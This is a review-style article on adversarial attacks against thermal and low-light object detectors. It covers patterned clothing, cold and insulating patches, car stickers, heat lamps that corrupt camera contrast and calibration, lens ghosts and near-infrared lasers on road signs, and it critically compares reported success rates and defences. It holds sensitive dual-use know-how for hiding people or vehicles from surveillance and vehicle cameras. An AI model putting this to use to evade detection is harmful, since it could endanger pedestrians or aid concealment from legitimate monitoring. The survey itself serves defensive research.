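To make the simulated images in the clothing study, Zhu and colleagues photographed real garments with a thermal camera, indoors and outdoors, day and night. They wrapped the photographs around a 3D model of a clothed person and pasted the model into thermal street scenes at random angles and distances. They then ran the detector on each scene and computed the gradient of the detector's confidence with respect to the position and rotation of every patch, which requires white-box access to the detector.

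The attack in *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (Hu and Shi, 2023) needs only the detector's scores. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which tests a population of candidate patterns and repeatedly moves each one towards the best patterns that it and the others have found. Against YOLOv3, the attack took an average of 68 queries per image.

A detector proposes many boxes for the same person, so if an attack lowers the confidence of only the highest-scoring box, another may take its place. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a loss that sums −log(1 − s), where s is a box's confidence score, over all candidate boxes on the person. Van Lier and colleagues used the same form of loss for their attack on video, but summed it over the whole frame.

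The pattern must also be possible to make. When Wei and colleagues let the optimisation scatter small spots freely over a person, the attack succeeded on 100% of their simulated images, but this fell to 93.6% when they required a compact shape.

### Heated elements and cold patches

The first physical attack on a thermal detector, in 2021, used a board of small light bulbs, and a later design put electric heating films into clothing. Hu and colleagues describe both in their survey of earlier work and point out that both designs need a power supply. Chen and colleagues add that heat spreads from such elements and blurs the edges of the pattern. A source of extra heat is also poorly suited to someone who wants to avoid notice on a thermal camera.

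Other researchers used hot and cold patches that need no power. Hu and Shi placed cold patches along curved lines under clothing. Their method succeeded in 94.8% of simulated cases, but averaged 67.2% with real people in front of the camera. Success ranged from 28% at 5.4 metres to 100% at 7.8 metres, with no steady trend across the seven distances tested between 4.8 and 8.4 metres. Differences in pose or placement may have mattered more than distance. A plain circle did better than the curves in the same simulation, at 97.2%, so the curves are not essential.

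The simulated attack also needed new curves for every image to reach 94.8%, which nobody could do with real patches on a moving person. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu and colleagues looked for one fixed pattern of cold patches that would work on anyone. They call it the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detection, although the clothing and car studies also use one pattern for many scenes and angles.

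The attack's headline success rate, 92.59%, comes from a physical test against one detector, YOLOv3, using 232 images taken at 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The attack hid the wearer in every image up to 6 metres and in 85% at 8.4 metres. The results for the other eight detectors are simulated, and the team optimised a separate pattern for each combination of detector and image collection. Average success across the nine detectors ranged from 53% to 78%, depending on the collection. On the main collection, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against Faster R-CNN, a widely used older detector, and 20% of the time against DETR, which uses a transformer.

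The attack worked much better on real people than in simulation, where it hid only 62% of people from the same YOLOv3 detector. Making and wearing a pattern normally weakens it, so the physical images were probably easier for the attacker. Hu and Shi suggest something similar about their own physical tests, in which the people looked much alike and the backgrounds were simple. In the simulations for *Thermal Topology Collapse*, even a random search for a good pattern reached 55%. The physical test included no randomly placed cold patches, so it did not measure how much the arrangement contributed.

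The patches' temperature is another limit. They stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours, but on a cold day the outside of a coat may be cooler than that, so the patches could look warm or hardly show.

### Insulating patches and clothing

The abstract of Wei and colleagues' 2023 study reports more than 90% success against pedestrian and vehicle detectors across different angles, distances, postures and scenes. The detailed results for pedestrians are lower in most conditions:

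| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Standing, seen from the front, 4 metres, indoors | 94.67% |
| Camera 10° to the side | 92.04% |
| Camera 20° to the side | 89.05% |
| Camera 30° to the side | 83.38% |
| Distance of 6 metres | 77.25% |
| Sitting | 76.70% |
| Outdoors | 87.70% |

Two of the seven conditions exceed 90%, and the mean is 86%. Each figure comes from about 200 frames of a 20-second video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 200 frames provide far less evidence than 200 separate encounters would.

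The 92.8% success rate for the vehicle comes from a single video, in which the attack succeeded in 696 of 750 frames. The paper's examples show the vehicle at 2 and 2.5 metres, and according to Zhu and colleagues' car study it was a model car. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a full-size vehicle can be hidden.

The 2026 clothing study has stronger controls. Zhu and colleagues filmed the same eight volunteers in the optimised clothing, in a version with randomly placed patches and in ordinary clothes. The volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The team took 6,000 images from 100 videos, a third for each kind of clothing. YOLOv9, a newer relative of YOLOv3, missed the wearers of the optimised clothing in 80.11% of images indoors and 76.85% outdoors. It missed them in 26.53% indoors and 23.03% outdoors when the patches were placed randomly,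 and in 7.12% and 8.38% when they wore ordinary clothes.

The effect was at least 77% from every side. For a person facing the camera, it stayed above 78% between 3 and 8 metres, then dropped quickly at longer distances as the pattern became too small in the image. When people standing crossed their arms, covering part of the pattern, it fell from 81% to 61%. Over five hours of wear, it fell from 83% to 78%.

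Weather made little difference to the success rate, which was 78% in sunshine, 76% under cloud and 75% in fog. But if the distances were the same as in the main experiment, the fog test was mild, because a few metres of fog absorb little radiation.

The choice of detector mattered much more. The clothing designed for YOLOv9 hid people from YOLOv8 in 50% of physical images and from the transformer-based DINO in 19%. Zhu and colleagues then made clothing with a new pattern optimised against three detectors at once. It hid people from YOLOv8 in 68% of images and from DINO in 57%, although neither was among the three. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use can therefore recover much of the lost effect by optimising the pattern against several others.

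### Stickers on real cars

Cars are harder to simulate than people because their heat is uneven, with a hot engine and much cooler panels. For the 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues built a 3D model from thermal photographs of a real car with its engine running. They then optimised the shapes and positions of low-emissivity stickers to hide the car from the Faster R-CNN detector.

They tested the stickers on two real cars of the same model, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. They took 3,688 images from 30 videos recorded in open-air and underground car parks. With the engines running, the detector missed the cars with optimised stickers in 91.49% of images, those with randomly shaped stickers in 6.21%, and those with no stickers in 0.66%. An hour after the engines stopped, it still missed the cars with optimised stickers in 88.42% of images. The small decline is consistent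 with cooler panels giving the film less contrast.

The gap between optimised and random stickers is the largest among the physical tests. Model cars are a poor substitute for real ones. On 1:24 scale models heated with hot water, the detector missed 19% without stickers and 35% with random ones, so part of any attack's success on a model comes from the detector's poor performance on models.

The simulation covered every viewing angle from ground level to directly overhead, but in the real-car test the camera stood on a tripod one to two metres high. Outside the simulation, the team tested steep views only on the scale models, so the 91.49% does not apply to a camera on a drone.

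The stickers' transfer to other detectors, with success rates between 73.35% and 95.80%, was also simulated. Some of those detectors were unreliable even without stickers. YOLOv3 missed the simulated car in 87% of images with the optimised stickers, 50% with random stickers and 25% with none.

### A surface that changes electrically

A fixed pattern that works in one place may fail in another, so Chen and colleagues built a panel of cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage. The wearer can switch patterns without heating or cooling anything. Their stated aim is to improve the survival of military assets, though all their tests are on people.

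The study's highest figure, 95.59%, comes from simulated patches on the team's own images. On a public collection of street images, the simulated attack hid 81.18% of people from YOLOv5. It transferred unevenly to other detectors, with 86% success against RetinaNet but only 24% against YOLOv8.

The physical results come from fixed patches and from the electrical panel. The fixed patches succeeded in 94.45% of cases indoors, at 2 to 8 metres. Outdoors, success depended on whether the pattern suited the background:

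| Patch and pattern | Among vegetation | In a city |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general pattern | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Fixed, designed for vegetation | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Fixed, designed for a city | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Electrical panel, vegetation pattern | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Electrical panel, city pattern | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55% for the dynamic patches, but the panel's best result in the table is 82.35%. Someone who split their time equally between the two settings and always showed the right pattern would average 69%, compared with about 62% for either pattern alone. Two fixed patches, swapped by hand, would average 86%.

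The panel is probably weaker because its grid of cells is coarser than the fixed pattern and its emissivity changes by only 0.32, which gives 2 to 3 °C of contrast in the image. It also cannot yet set a pattern by itself, and Chen and colleagues leave automatic sensing of the surroundings to future work.

### When does a detector count as fooled?

These studies count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence falls below the threshold for reporting an object, so a high threshold makes the attacker's task easier. If a patch lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, the person counts as hidden at a threshold of 0.7 but is still detected at 0.5.

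Yong and colleagues reproduced earlier attacks on about 120 pedestrian images and varied the detection threshold. One patch, designed for both visible and infrared cameras, succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6. They write that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 can reduce a success rate from over 90% to below 20%.

They also cut their own patch from heat-blocking material and filmed a person carrying it at distances from 45 metres down to 15. The table shows how often YOLOv3 missed that person at three thresholds.

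| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 metres | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 metres | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 metres | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The success rate highlighted in the abstract, over 88% beyond 25 metres, is for a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.1, the same patch hides almost nobody. In separate tests at 20 metres, success at a threshold of 0.5 ranged from 44% when the camera moved to 100% when the patch was on the person's back. At 0.3, it never exceeded 48%.

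Average precision can lead to a different conclusion from the success rate because it also counts low-confidence boxes. In simulation, the patch lowered YOLOv3's confidence by about 0.7 on average, but its average precision fell only from 1.0 to 0.91, because most boxes were still in the right place and ranked above the false ones. For Faster R-CNN, average precision fell to 0.21, so lowering the confidence threshold would have recovered far fewer people.

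A very low threshold is no free defence, because it fills the screen with false alarms. Zhu and colleagues defend 0.7 in the clothing study on these grounds and cite earlier work that used 0.6 or 0.7. The best setting depends on what a false alarm costs, and an army that fears missing a person might accept many. The curve of success against threshold that Yong and colleagues recommend lets each user read off the relevant figure. Most of the headline results come from a single setting:

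| Physical test | Threshold | Distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, insulating patch | 0.5 | 4–6 metres | 77–95% |
| Hu and Shi, cold curves | 0.5 | 4.8–8.4 metres | 28–100% |
| Zhu and colleagues, car stickers | 0.6 | various | 91% |
| Zhu and colleagues, clothing | 0.7 | 3–7 metres | 77–80% |
| Hu and colleagues, fixed cold patches | 0.5 | 4.8–8.4 metres | 85–100% |
| Chen and colleagues, fixed patches indoors | 0.3 | 2–8 metres | 94% |

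The indoor test by Chen and colleagues used the strictest threshold in the table, 0.3, so its 94% is more impressive than a similar figure at 0.6 or 0.7.

Methods also tend to do much worse when competing researchers test them. The compact insulating patch that scored 93.6% in Wei and colleagues' own simulation reached 24% when Chen and colleagues tested it on people, and 15% when Zhu and colleagues adapted it to their simulated car. Part of the gap reflects a real difference between the tests, since Wei and colleagues tailored a patch to each image, while Zhu and colleagues needed one pattern for every view. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's.

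The studies also disagree about distance. The clothing loses its effect beyond 8 metres, while the patch by Yong and colleagues works best beyond 25. One large shape may remain distinct at an image size where many small patches blur together, and at close range the detector picks up more of the uncovered body. The lens and sensor also determine how many pixels a person fills, so a distance in metres means little without them. The longest distance in these tests is 45 metres, whereas the US Army's public recordings of vehicles begin at 1,000 metres.

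## Why is a thermal camera's own image processing exposed?

A thermal camera sets its contrast, and often its calibration, based on the scene, so one very hot object can change how everything else in the image looks. In outdoor tests with three commercial cameras, a cheap heat lamp made detectors miss pedestrians in plain view. It also left false pedestrians in the image after it was gone. Unlike a patch, the lamp doesn't have to be on the person it hides.

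The evidence comes mainly from *The Heat is On*, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They found weaknesses in three stages before the neural network: contrast, calibration and the lens. They tested three uncooled long-wave cameras, the FLIR Boson for cars, the InfiRay T2S for robots and the XK-C130 for drones.

The team first measured each effect indoors, then added the recorded effects to public street images from FLIR and ran three thermal detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) on them. According to the abstract, two fusion models, which also use a visible-light image, lost 45% of their mean average precision. Finally, the team filmed outdoors by day and night from a small robot vehicle and a car travelling at 40 km/h.

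### How a hot object uses up the contrast

The contrast step has to fit thousands of raw levels into the 256 shades that the detector receives. The simplest way is linear:

g = 255 · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

where v is a pixel's raw count, v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest counts in the frame, and g is the resulting shade.

Suppose a person is 100 counts above the background. If the scene spans 1,000 counts, the person appears about 25 shades brighter than the background. If a hot object stretches the span to 10,000 counts, the difference shrinks to under 3 shades. The raw data still contain the 100-count difference, but the image that reaches the detector barely shows it.

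Because the formula uses the highest and lowest values in the whole frame, the hot object can be anywhere in view. Indoors, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that a pedestrian's brightness fell by the same proportion wherever the pedestrian stood. The largest drop was 91%, close to the 90% in the example above. The drop shrank as the lamp moved away from the camera, but was still 50% at 20 metres.

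A better neural network can't simply undo the damage done by the camera's processing. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) reviewed nine public collections of infrared drone images in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* and found that the contrast mapping changes from frame to frame in the vast majority of them. The raw signal generally can't be recovered without the camera's settings, which the collections rarely include.

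Engineers already knew that hot objects reduce contrast in thermal images. FLIR's *Basic AGC for Radiometric Lepton images* shows a faint handprint almost vanishing from a linear image that also contains a hot machine part. In *Dynamic-range compression and contrast enhancement in infrared imaging systems*, Branchitta, Diani and colleagues (2008) judged contrast methods partly on how well they handled very warm objects. The new work treats this loss of contrast as something an attacker can cause on purpose, and measures its effect on a detector.

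### Two accounts of plateau equalisation

Few cameras rely on the plain linear formula. The most common method in the collections that Lenhard and colleagues reviewed is histogram equalisation, which gives more of the display range to raw levels that more pixels share. This suits large backgrounds. But Mooney, Silverman and DiSalvo point out in *Noise immune automated contrast control for infrared cameras*, a US Air Force patent, that sky, ground and foliage take up most of the shades, so smaller objects, which are usually hotter, lose detail.

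Their remedy is plateau equalisation. The camera counts the pixels at each raw level, but stops counting when it reaches a fixed plateau P:

g(v) = 255 · Σ_{u ≤ v} min(h(u), P) / Σ_{all u} min(h(u), P)

Here h(u) is the number of pixels at level u. If P is 1, every level that occurs in the scene gets an equal share of the display, however many pixels it has. If P is higher than every count, the limit has no effect and the result is ordinary histogram equalisation, which *Plateau equalization algorithm for real-time display of high-quality infrared imagery* (Vickers, 1996) also treats as a special case.

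Bhupathiraju and colleagues define the method differently. In their account, the camera clips the histogram's peaks at the plateau limit and redistributes the clipped part over the rest of the image. If no peak reaches the limit, nothing is redistributed and the conversion becomes linear. This would make scenes with a wide mix of temperatures the most exposed, because their pixels spread thinly over many levels. With a limit of 3,500, the team counts 32% of the frames in FLIR's street collection as exposed, and 56% and 70% in two other collections.

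When the limit is above every peak, the textbook formula gives ordinary histogram equalisation, which differs from the paper's result. Under ordinary equalisation, a pixel's shade depends on how many other pixels are colder, so a hot object that covers 1% of the frame could lower a person's shade by at most about 2.5 levels, however hot it was. A FLIR manual for one of its short-wave cameras also conflicts with the paper, since it associates a nearly linear conversion with a low plateau value, not a high one.

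The disagreement affects how an owner should set the camera. The paper's account implies that a lower plateau is safer. FLIR's *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark* suggests slowing the camera's reaction, and possibly raising the plateau, if the image changes too much when a new object appears. Slowing the reaction would probably delay the loss of contrast from a hot object that stays in view, but not prevent it.

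Whatever the correct definition, the dimming that Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured fits the linear formula. But in the outdoor tests with pedestrians, they set the Boson's plateau limit above the image's histogram to bring out the linear behaviour, so their results for that camera may not hold at its factory setting.

### Pedestrians the detectors missed

The abstract reports a 50% drop in mean average precision for pedestrians, but the detailed results are hard to match to that figure. With a hot enough source, YOLOv5 fell from 0.35 to below 0.1, YOLOv8 from 0.30 to below 0.1, and Faster R-CNN from 0.73 to below 0.1. These are relative losses of at least 71%, 67% and 86%, or at least 25, 20 and 63 percentage points. The two YOLO detectors were already poor at finding pedestrians in these images. Hiding cars required a hotter source.

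These scores come from simulated images. The team pasted recordings of the lamp into raw street images and then applied the linear formula, so the test assumes that the camera behaves linearly. It measures how much a detector's performance drops in that case, but not how often a camera would behave that way.

In outdoor tests without the lamp, all three detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the lamp on, they missed the pedestrian in every image from the Boson and the T2S, at each distance from 5 to 12 metres, day and night. The XK-C130 was less affected, and at night Faster R-CNN still found the pedestrian in up to 46% of its images. The XK-C130's manufacturer doesn't disclose its contrast method, which the team suspects differs from standard plateau equalisation.

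When the car drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian 50 metres away, the detectors missed the pedestrian in 100% of the Boson's images, 93% to 100% of the T2S's, and 43% to 78% of the XK-C130's. The conference slides by Bhupathiraju and colleagues list 73% for the T2S, which is lower than the paper's range.

Other contrast methods did not solve the problem. When the team simulated a hot source and used CLAHE, which adjusts contrast separately in each region of the image, the detectors missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians. They missed 72% to 87% with a method that splits the histogram in two at its mean. Some of those misses would have happened anyway, since the detectors also scored low on the same dataset without a lamp.

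The lamp is invisible to the naked eye but would be one of the brightest things in the thermal image. A crew watching the screen would probably notice it, even if they could no longer see the person.

### Calibration that keeps a trace of the heat

The elements of a thermal sensor don't respond identically. If the radiation reaching element i is s, its reading is roughly

r_i = a_i · s + b_i

where the gain a_i and the offset b_i differ slightly from one element to the next. Left alone, these differences lay a fixed pattern of specks or stripes over every image. Non-uniformity correction estimates a_i and b_i and reverses their effect. The two-point method does so by pointing the sensor at uniform surfaces of two known temperatures, which gives two equations for each element's two unknowns.

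An uncooled camera needs repeated calibration because its errors drift, as *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021) describes. Many cameras therefore close a shutter from time to time so that every element faces the same surface. This briefly interrupts the picture, which is a drawback in a moving car. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, modern automotive cameras instead estimate the errors from ordinary images of the road. The scene changes constantly while a faulty element stays in place, so averaging many frames should leave mainly the fault.

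A hot object that stays in one part of the picture upsets that average. The team models the camera's estimate as

E_new = w · x + (1 − w) · E_old

where x is the latest reading and w is the weight given to it, about 0.2 for the T2S. If the reading jumps and stays high, the estimate absorbs 20% of the jump after one update, 36% after two and 67% after five. The camera then treats that part of the heat as an error and subtracts it. When the hot object leaves, the subtraction continues, and a dark patch in the object's shape remains until the next recalibration, which can be minutes later.

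Detectors mark the patch as a pedestrian if it has the outline of a person, even though it is darker than its surroundings. The team thinks the outline matters most, since a walking figure with distinct arms and legs worked best. In 3,749 simulated street images, the false figure had success rates of 94% against YOLOv5, 91% against YOLOv8 and 100% against Faster R-CNN.

Outdoors at night, the attack's best results on the three cameras were between 90% and 100%. By day, they were still 100% on the T2S and the XK-C130 but fell to 73% on the Boson, because the patch stands out less against warm surfaces. In the test with a car driving 500 metres at 40 km/h, each of the three detectors reported the false pedestrian in at least 91.8% of images from the T2S, 83.6% from the XK-C130 and 55.1% from the Boson. The 91% in the abstract is therefore the result for the most vulnerable of the three cameras.

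This attack would probably work less well in practice, for two reasons. The lamp was half a metre from two of the cameras and three metres from the Boson, so the attacker needs to get very close to the vehicle. The false pedestrian also stays in the same place in the image while the car moves and turns, so a system that tracks objects over time might reject it. The experiments did not test this, because they counted only detections in single images.

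A camera that calibrates only against a closed shutter should be less exposed, because the scene does not enter the measurement.

### Ghosts in the lens

Part of the light from a bright source bounces between the surfaces of a lens and forms a second, fainter image called a ghost. It appears opposite the source, at the same distance from the optical centre:

(x_ghost, y_ghost) = (2x_centre − x_source, 2y_centre − y_source)

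In a 640 × 512 pixel image with its optical centre at (320, 256), a source at (500, 300) would produce a ghost at (140, 212).

In ordinary cameras, ghosts usually take the polygonal shape of the aperture. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that in thermal cameras, which have circular apertures and special lens materials, ghosts keep the shape of the heat source. A person-shaped heat source can therefore produce a person-shaped ghost where nobody is standing.

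In simulation, the attack had success rates of about 99% or more against all three detectors. In practice, it worked on only one camera, the Boson. The ghosts in the T2S and the XK-C130 were too weak for any detector to pick up. On the Boson, the success rate reached 100% in some stationary tests, but when the robot vehicle approached the lamp at 2.5 km/h, it was 76% for Faster R-CNN and 28% and 24% for the YOLO detectors. The source had to be within about two metres of the camera.

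| Test in motion | Boson | T2S | XK-C130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian missed, 40 km/h | 100% | 93–100% | 43–78% |
| False pedestrian after calibration, 40 km/h | at least 55.1% | at least 91.8% | at least 83.6% |
| Ghost pedestrian, 2.5 km/h | 24–76% | too weak | too weak |

The Boson's results come from different configurations. Linear conversion dims ghosts along with everything else, so the team had to prevent it when measuring ghosts in the laboratory, but the tests for missed pedestrians depended on it. According to the slides, fixing one weakness alone can make another worse. For example, a camera that preserves faint detail next to a hot object also preserves that object's ghost.

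### Three defences inside the camera

The team wrote a countermeasure for each stage. For the contrast stage, the software finds the sharp spike that a concentrated heat source makes in the histogram and excludes those levels when assigning shades, so the rest of the scene keeps its contrast. In a test with a person standing beside the lamp, Faster R-CNN detected the person in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres, and 100% at 10 and 5 metres. According to the slides, the defence raised detection from 0% to 96%.

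According to the paper's introduction, this defence cuts the drop in mean average precision from 50% to 4%. The tests described in the section on defences use detection rates instead, so it is hard to tell which conditions the 4% covers. Those tests also involve one stationary person and one detector.

To check for side effects, the team processed 565 street images that contained only harmless heat sources, such as sunlight. The results had a structural similarity of 0.96 to those of ordinary plateau equalisation, where 1 means identical. The method probably loses detail in the hottest areas. FLIR describes the same loss with a simpler remedy, capping the temperature range, which would leave a firefighter unable to tell which part of a fire was hottest. A detector may rely on the hot engine and exhaust to recognise a military vehicle.

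The defence for calibration keeps a counter for each pixel. If a pixel's estimated error rises for too many frames in a row (the limit depends on the camera), the software stops updating that pixel until the estimate falls again. The defence suppressed the false object in recordings from the Boson. When a person stood in front of the camera for five minutes, the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds because small body movements kept resetting the counter, and Faster R-CNN still detected the person with 92% confidence.

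Pausing the updates also leaves genuine drift uncorrected. This could matter just after a camera is switched on, when its own warming might raise the estimates steadily across the whole image. The published tests don't cover that case.

The software suppresses ghosts by finding regions hotter than a set limit and dimming the area directly opposite. The limit is well above body temperature, so people do not trigger it. This worked on every ghost in the team's tests, but it might also dim a real person who appears opposite a hot object, such as an exhaust pipe. A lens hood would also reduce ghosts, but it would narrow the field of view.

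None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the defences and tried to evade them. Such an attacker could, for example, use a heat source without a sharp edge in the histogram, which might be harder for the contrast defence to find.

All three defences also need access to the processing inside the camera, which the manufacturer controls. Sara Rampazzi, whose group led the research, says in the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) that the data are already altered by the time a drone or car uses them. The team informed the manufacturers, but Rampazzi does not expect to hear whether they change anything. Aaryan and Zhou reach a similar view in their survey of thermal attacks on vehicles, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026). They recommend controls within the camera's processing for weaknesses that arise there, and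 more robust detectors for patterns worn or placed in the scene.

### Sensor noise and radio interference

The calibration attack is the clearest published case of an attacker using a thermal camera's non-uniformity correction against it. Less work has been published on imitating sensor faults. Su and colleagues compared their airflow pattern with four simpler disturbances, two of which imitated sensor faults. On average, stripes like those from faulty readout electronics changed scene labels most often of the four, while uneven gains and offsets like those of a drifting sensor changed them least often.

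Both faults existed only in software. An attacker would need access to the image stream to add them, and could then add a more effective pattern. Su and colleagues also cite two earlier papers as attacks that use non-uniformity and fixed-pattern noise, but both titles refer to removing such noise.

Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image without heat or access to the software. The wiring between a sensor and its processor can act as an antenna, so a strong nearby radio signal may add false values to the data. In the 2022 study of a thermal sensor that Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite, the interference also interrupted the transmission. Such effects would blind a detector or degrade its input, which is cruder than hiding one chosen object.

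Researchers have gained finer control over ordinary cameras. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues used interference to produce glitches with chosen positions and widths in images from eight off-the-shelf camera systems. It is unclear how much of this applies to thermal cameras. In *SoK*, a review of electromagnetic attacks on machines, Jiang, Long and colleagues found that existing studies are often specific to one device. The review covers more than 80 attacks and defences, according to its project page.

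One possible defence is to monitor the strip of "optically black" pixels that many image sensors use as a reference for darkness. No light can reach these pixels, so an unexpected change in their values may reveal an injected signal. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) examines this idea on four ordinary sensors in a laboratory, with the antenna a few centimetres away by default. The tests did not include a thermal sensor.

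### What could carry over to cooled military cameras?

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested only uncooled cameras, which are common in cars and small drones. Many longer-range military systems use cooled mid-wave cameras, and the three weaknesses do not apply equally to them.

Loss of contrast is the problem most likely to apply to cooled cameras too. They also have to fit a wide range of raw levels into a picture with fewer shades, and the Air Force patent describes the problem for infrared cameras in general. It may be worse in the mid-wave band because of how radiation varies with temperature. By Planck's law, a surface at 500 K gives off about 120 times as much radiation as one at 300 K at a mid-wave wavelength of 4 micrometres, but only about 7 times as much at a long-wave wavelength of 10 micrometres. A person's contrast with the background is also greater in the mid-wave band, but the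 increase is much smaller. If the camera converts raw levels to shades linearly, the hot surface would therefore take up roughly seven times as much of the display range, relative to the person, as it would in a long-wave image.

That calculation ignores saturation, which limits how far a very hot object can stretch the range. Military designers also have good reason to prepare for fires, flares and burning vehicles, so their contrast software may already handle such scenes, though the published tests can't show whether it does.

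The calibration attack is less certain to work on cooled sensors. They also need non-uniformity correction, as *Real-time implementation of two-point nonuniformity correction for IR-CCD imagery* illustrates for one kind of infrared camera, but a refrigerator holds the detector at a steady temperature, which removes a major cause of drift. The camera may also correct itself against an internal reference surface. Heat in the scene could leave a false object in the image only if the camera updates its correction from the scene.

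Lenhard and colleagues found lens reflections in a large public collection of mid-wave drone images. The lens and its coatings determine whether such reflections keep the shape of a heat source and whether they are strong enough for a detector to report. Two of the three commercial cameras failed to produce a usable ghost even at close range, and a military sight normally looks at objects hundreds or thousands of metres away.

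## What changes when a camera works with very little light?

A camera that depends on reflected light captures less information as the scene darkens, and the adjustments that compensate for this give attackers new ways to interfere. Some night-driving cameras also lack an infrared-blocking filter, so they record light that people can't see. In outdoor tests, an invisible laser spot on a road sign made software misread the sign in 80% to 100% of video frames. Almost all of this research concerns cars and road signs, not people or military vehicles.

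### Few photons, high gain and long exposure

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. The sensor's electronics add an error of their own, the read noise r. For an object that is brighter than its background by a fraction c, the contrast relative to the noise is roughly

c · N / √(N + r²)

Suppose a coat is 10% brighter than the wall behind it, and r is 3. With 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 1,000 photons and the noise is about 100, a ratio of 10. With 25 photons per pixel, the difference is 2.5 and the noise is about 5.8, a ratio of 0.43. A detector would have to combine about 540 of these dark pixels to reach the same ratio as one bright pixel. A nearby person covers that many pixels, but a distant one may not.

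Raising the gain brightens the picture but amplifies the noise along with the signal. A longer exposure collects more photons, though anything that moves will blur.

Detectors can lose accuracy suddenly as light fades. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared four detectors and found a steep drop between dusk and night. The most robust, RT-DETR, kept 98% of its normal mean average precision at dusk but only 37% in severe darkness, where Faster R-CNN kept 28%. When a detector is already close to missing its target, an attacker probably needs only a small disturbance to make it fail.

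### Light that drivers can't see

Humans can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while ordinary silicon sensors respond up to about 1,000. Most cameras have a filter that blocks this near-infrared light. Without one, the light passes through the red, green and blue filters over the pixels, and the camera records it as a false purple, magenta or orange.

Carmakers have reasons to leave the filter out. It adds cost, reduces vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025).

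In *Invisible Reflections*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited the missing filter. Their attacker hides a near-infrared laser by the roadside and shines a round spot on a sign. The laser stays fixed on the sign, so the attacker doesn't have to track a moving car. The attacker needs to know that the car's camera has no filter, and to be able to query a similar recognition model and see its confidence scores. Software then searches for the spot's best position, size and power, counting any misreading of the sign as a success.

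Indoors, at 3 metres, the optimised spot defeated every model tested. Randomly placed spots succeeded in 0% to 20% of trials on stop signs and 10% to 100% on speed-limit signs, so optimisation was less important for speed-limit signs.

The team then drove a camera towards the signs from 12 metres away, at three speeds from 5 to 13 km/h. The table gives the range of success rates across these speeds for classifiers trained on different collections of signs.

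| Sign and classifier | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, trained on US signs | 100% | 91–100% |
| Stop sign, trained on German signs | 85–99% | 80–88% |
| Speed limit, two classifiers trained on US signs | 99–100% | 100% |

The daytime results come from moderate light, about 980 lux in the stationary tests. For those tests, Sato and colleagues moved the laser closer to the sign, from 3 metres to 1.5 metres, to get enough power onto it safely. They did not test strong sunshine and don't expect the attack to work in it without a more dangerous laser.

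The stop-sign attack was fragile in other ways. A spot optimised for the detector YOLOv3 at 6 metres failed completely at 4, 5 and 7 metres. Spots optimised for one kind of classifier never fooled two of the three other kinds. At least one of the four cameras in the study had a filter until the team removed it.

The team detected the attack by looking for speckle, the grainy pattern that appears when laser light scatters off a rough surface and the scattered waves interfere. Their software looks for regions with both a suspicious colour and unusually fine grain. By day, it caught 96% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean ones. At night, it caught 92% and raised false alarms on 6.7%. Each figure comes from only 75 images, so the night-time false alarms amount to five images. The paper's introduction pairs the daytime detection rate with the night-time false-alarm rate.

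Zimmer and colleagues tried the harder task of making a classifier report a particular wrong sign, by projecting a near-infrared pattern instead of a single spot. In simulation, the classifier misread German stop signs as the chosen speed limits about 76% of the time in near darkness, but 15% or less in bright light. A lamp of fixed power adds the same amount of light at any hour, but in daylight that is a much smaller share of what the camera records.

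### Attacks that depend on darkness

A long exposure can itself be part of the attack. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, placed a spinning near-infrared display in front of road signs. The camera captures the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one rotation:

t_exposure ≥ 1 / f_rotation

A display that turns 30 times a second needs an exposure of at least 1/30 of a second, which is plausible at night. In daylight, a camera might use an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, so the display would have to turn 1,000 times a second.

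At night, a spinning light display showing a plain bright disc made two classifiers misread stop and speed-limit signs in 73% to 100% of frames at 5 to 20 metres. A two-part pattern was less reliable. On one classifier, its success rate against the stop sign fell from 100% at 5 metres to under 1% at 15 metres, which the team attributes to a camera exposure shorter than one rotation of the display. When the display spun with its lights off, both classifiers read every sign correctly.

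An infrared-blocking filter stopped the attack completely, but it blocks the extra light the camera was built to use. Kühr and colleagues also wrote software that looks for the false colour around overexposed areas. It raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, but caught 55% to 99% of attacks, depending on the test.

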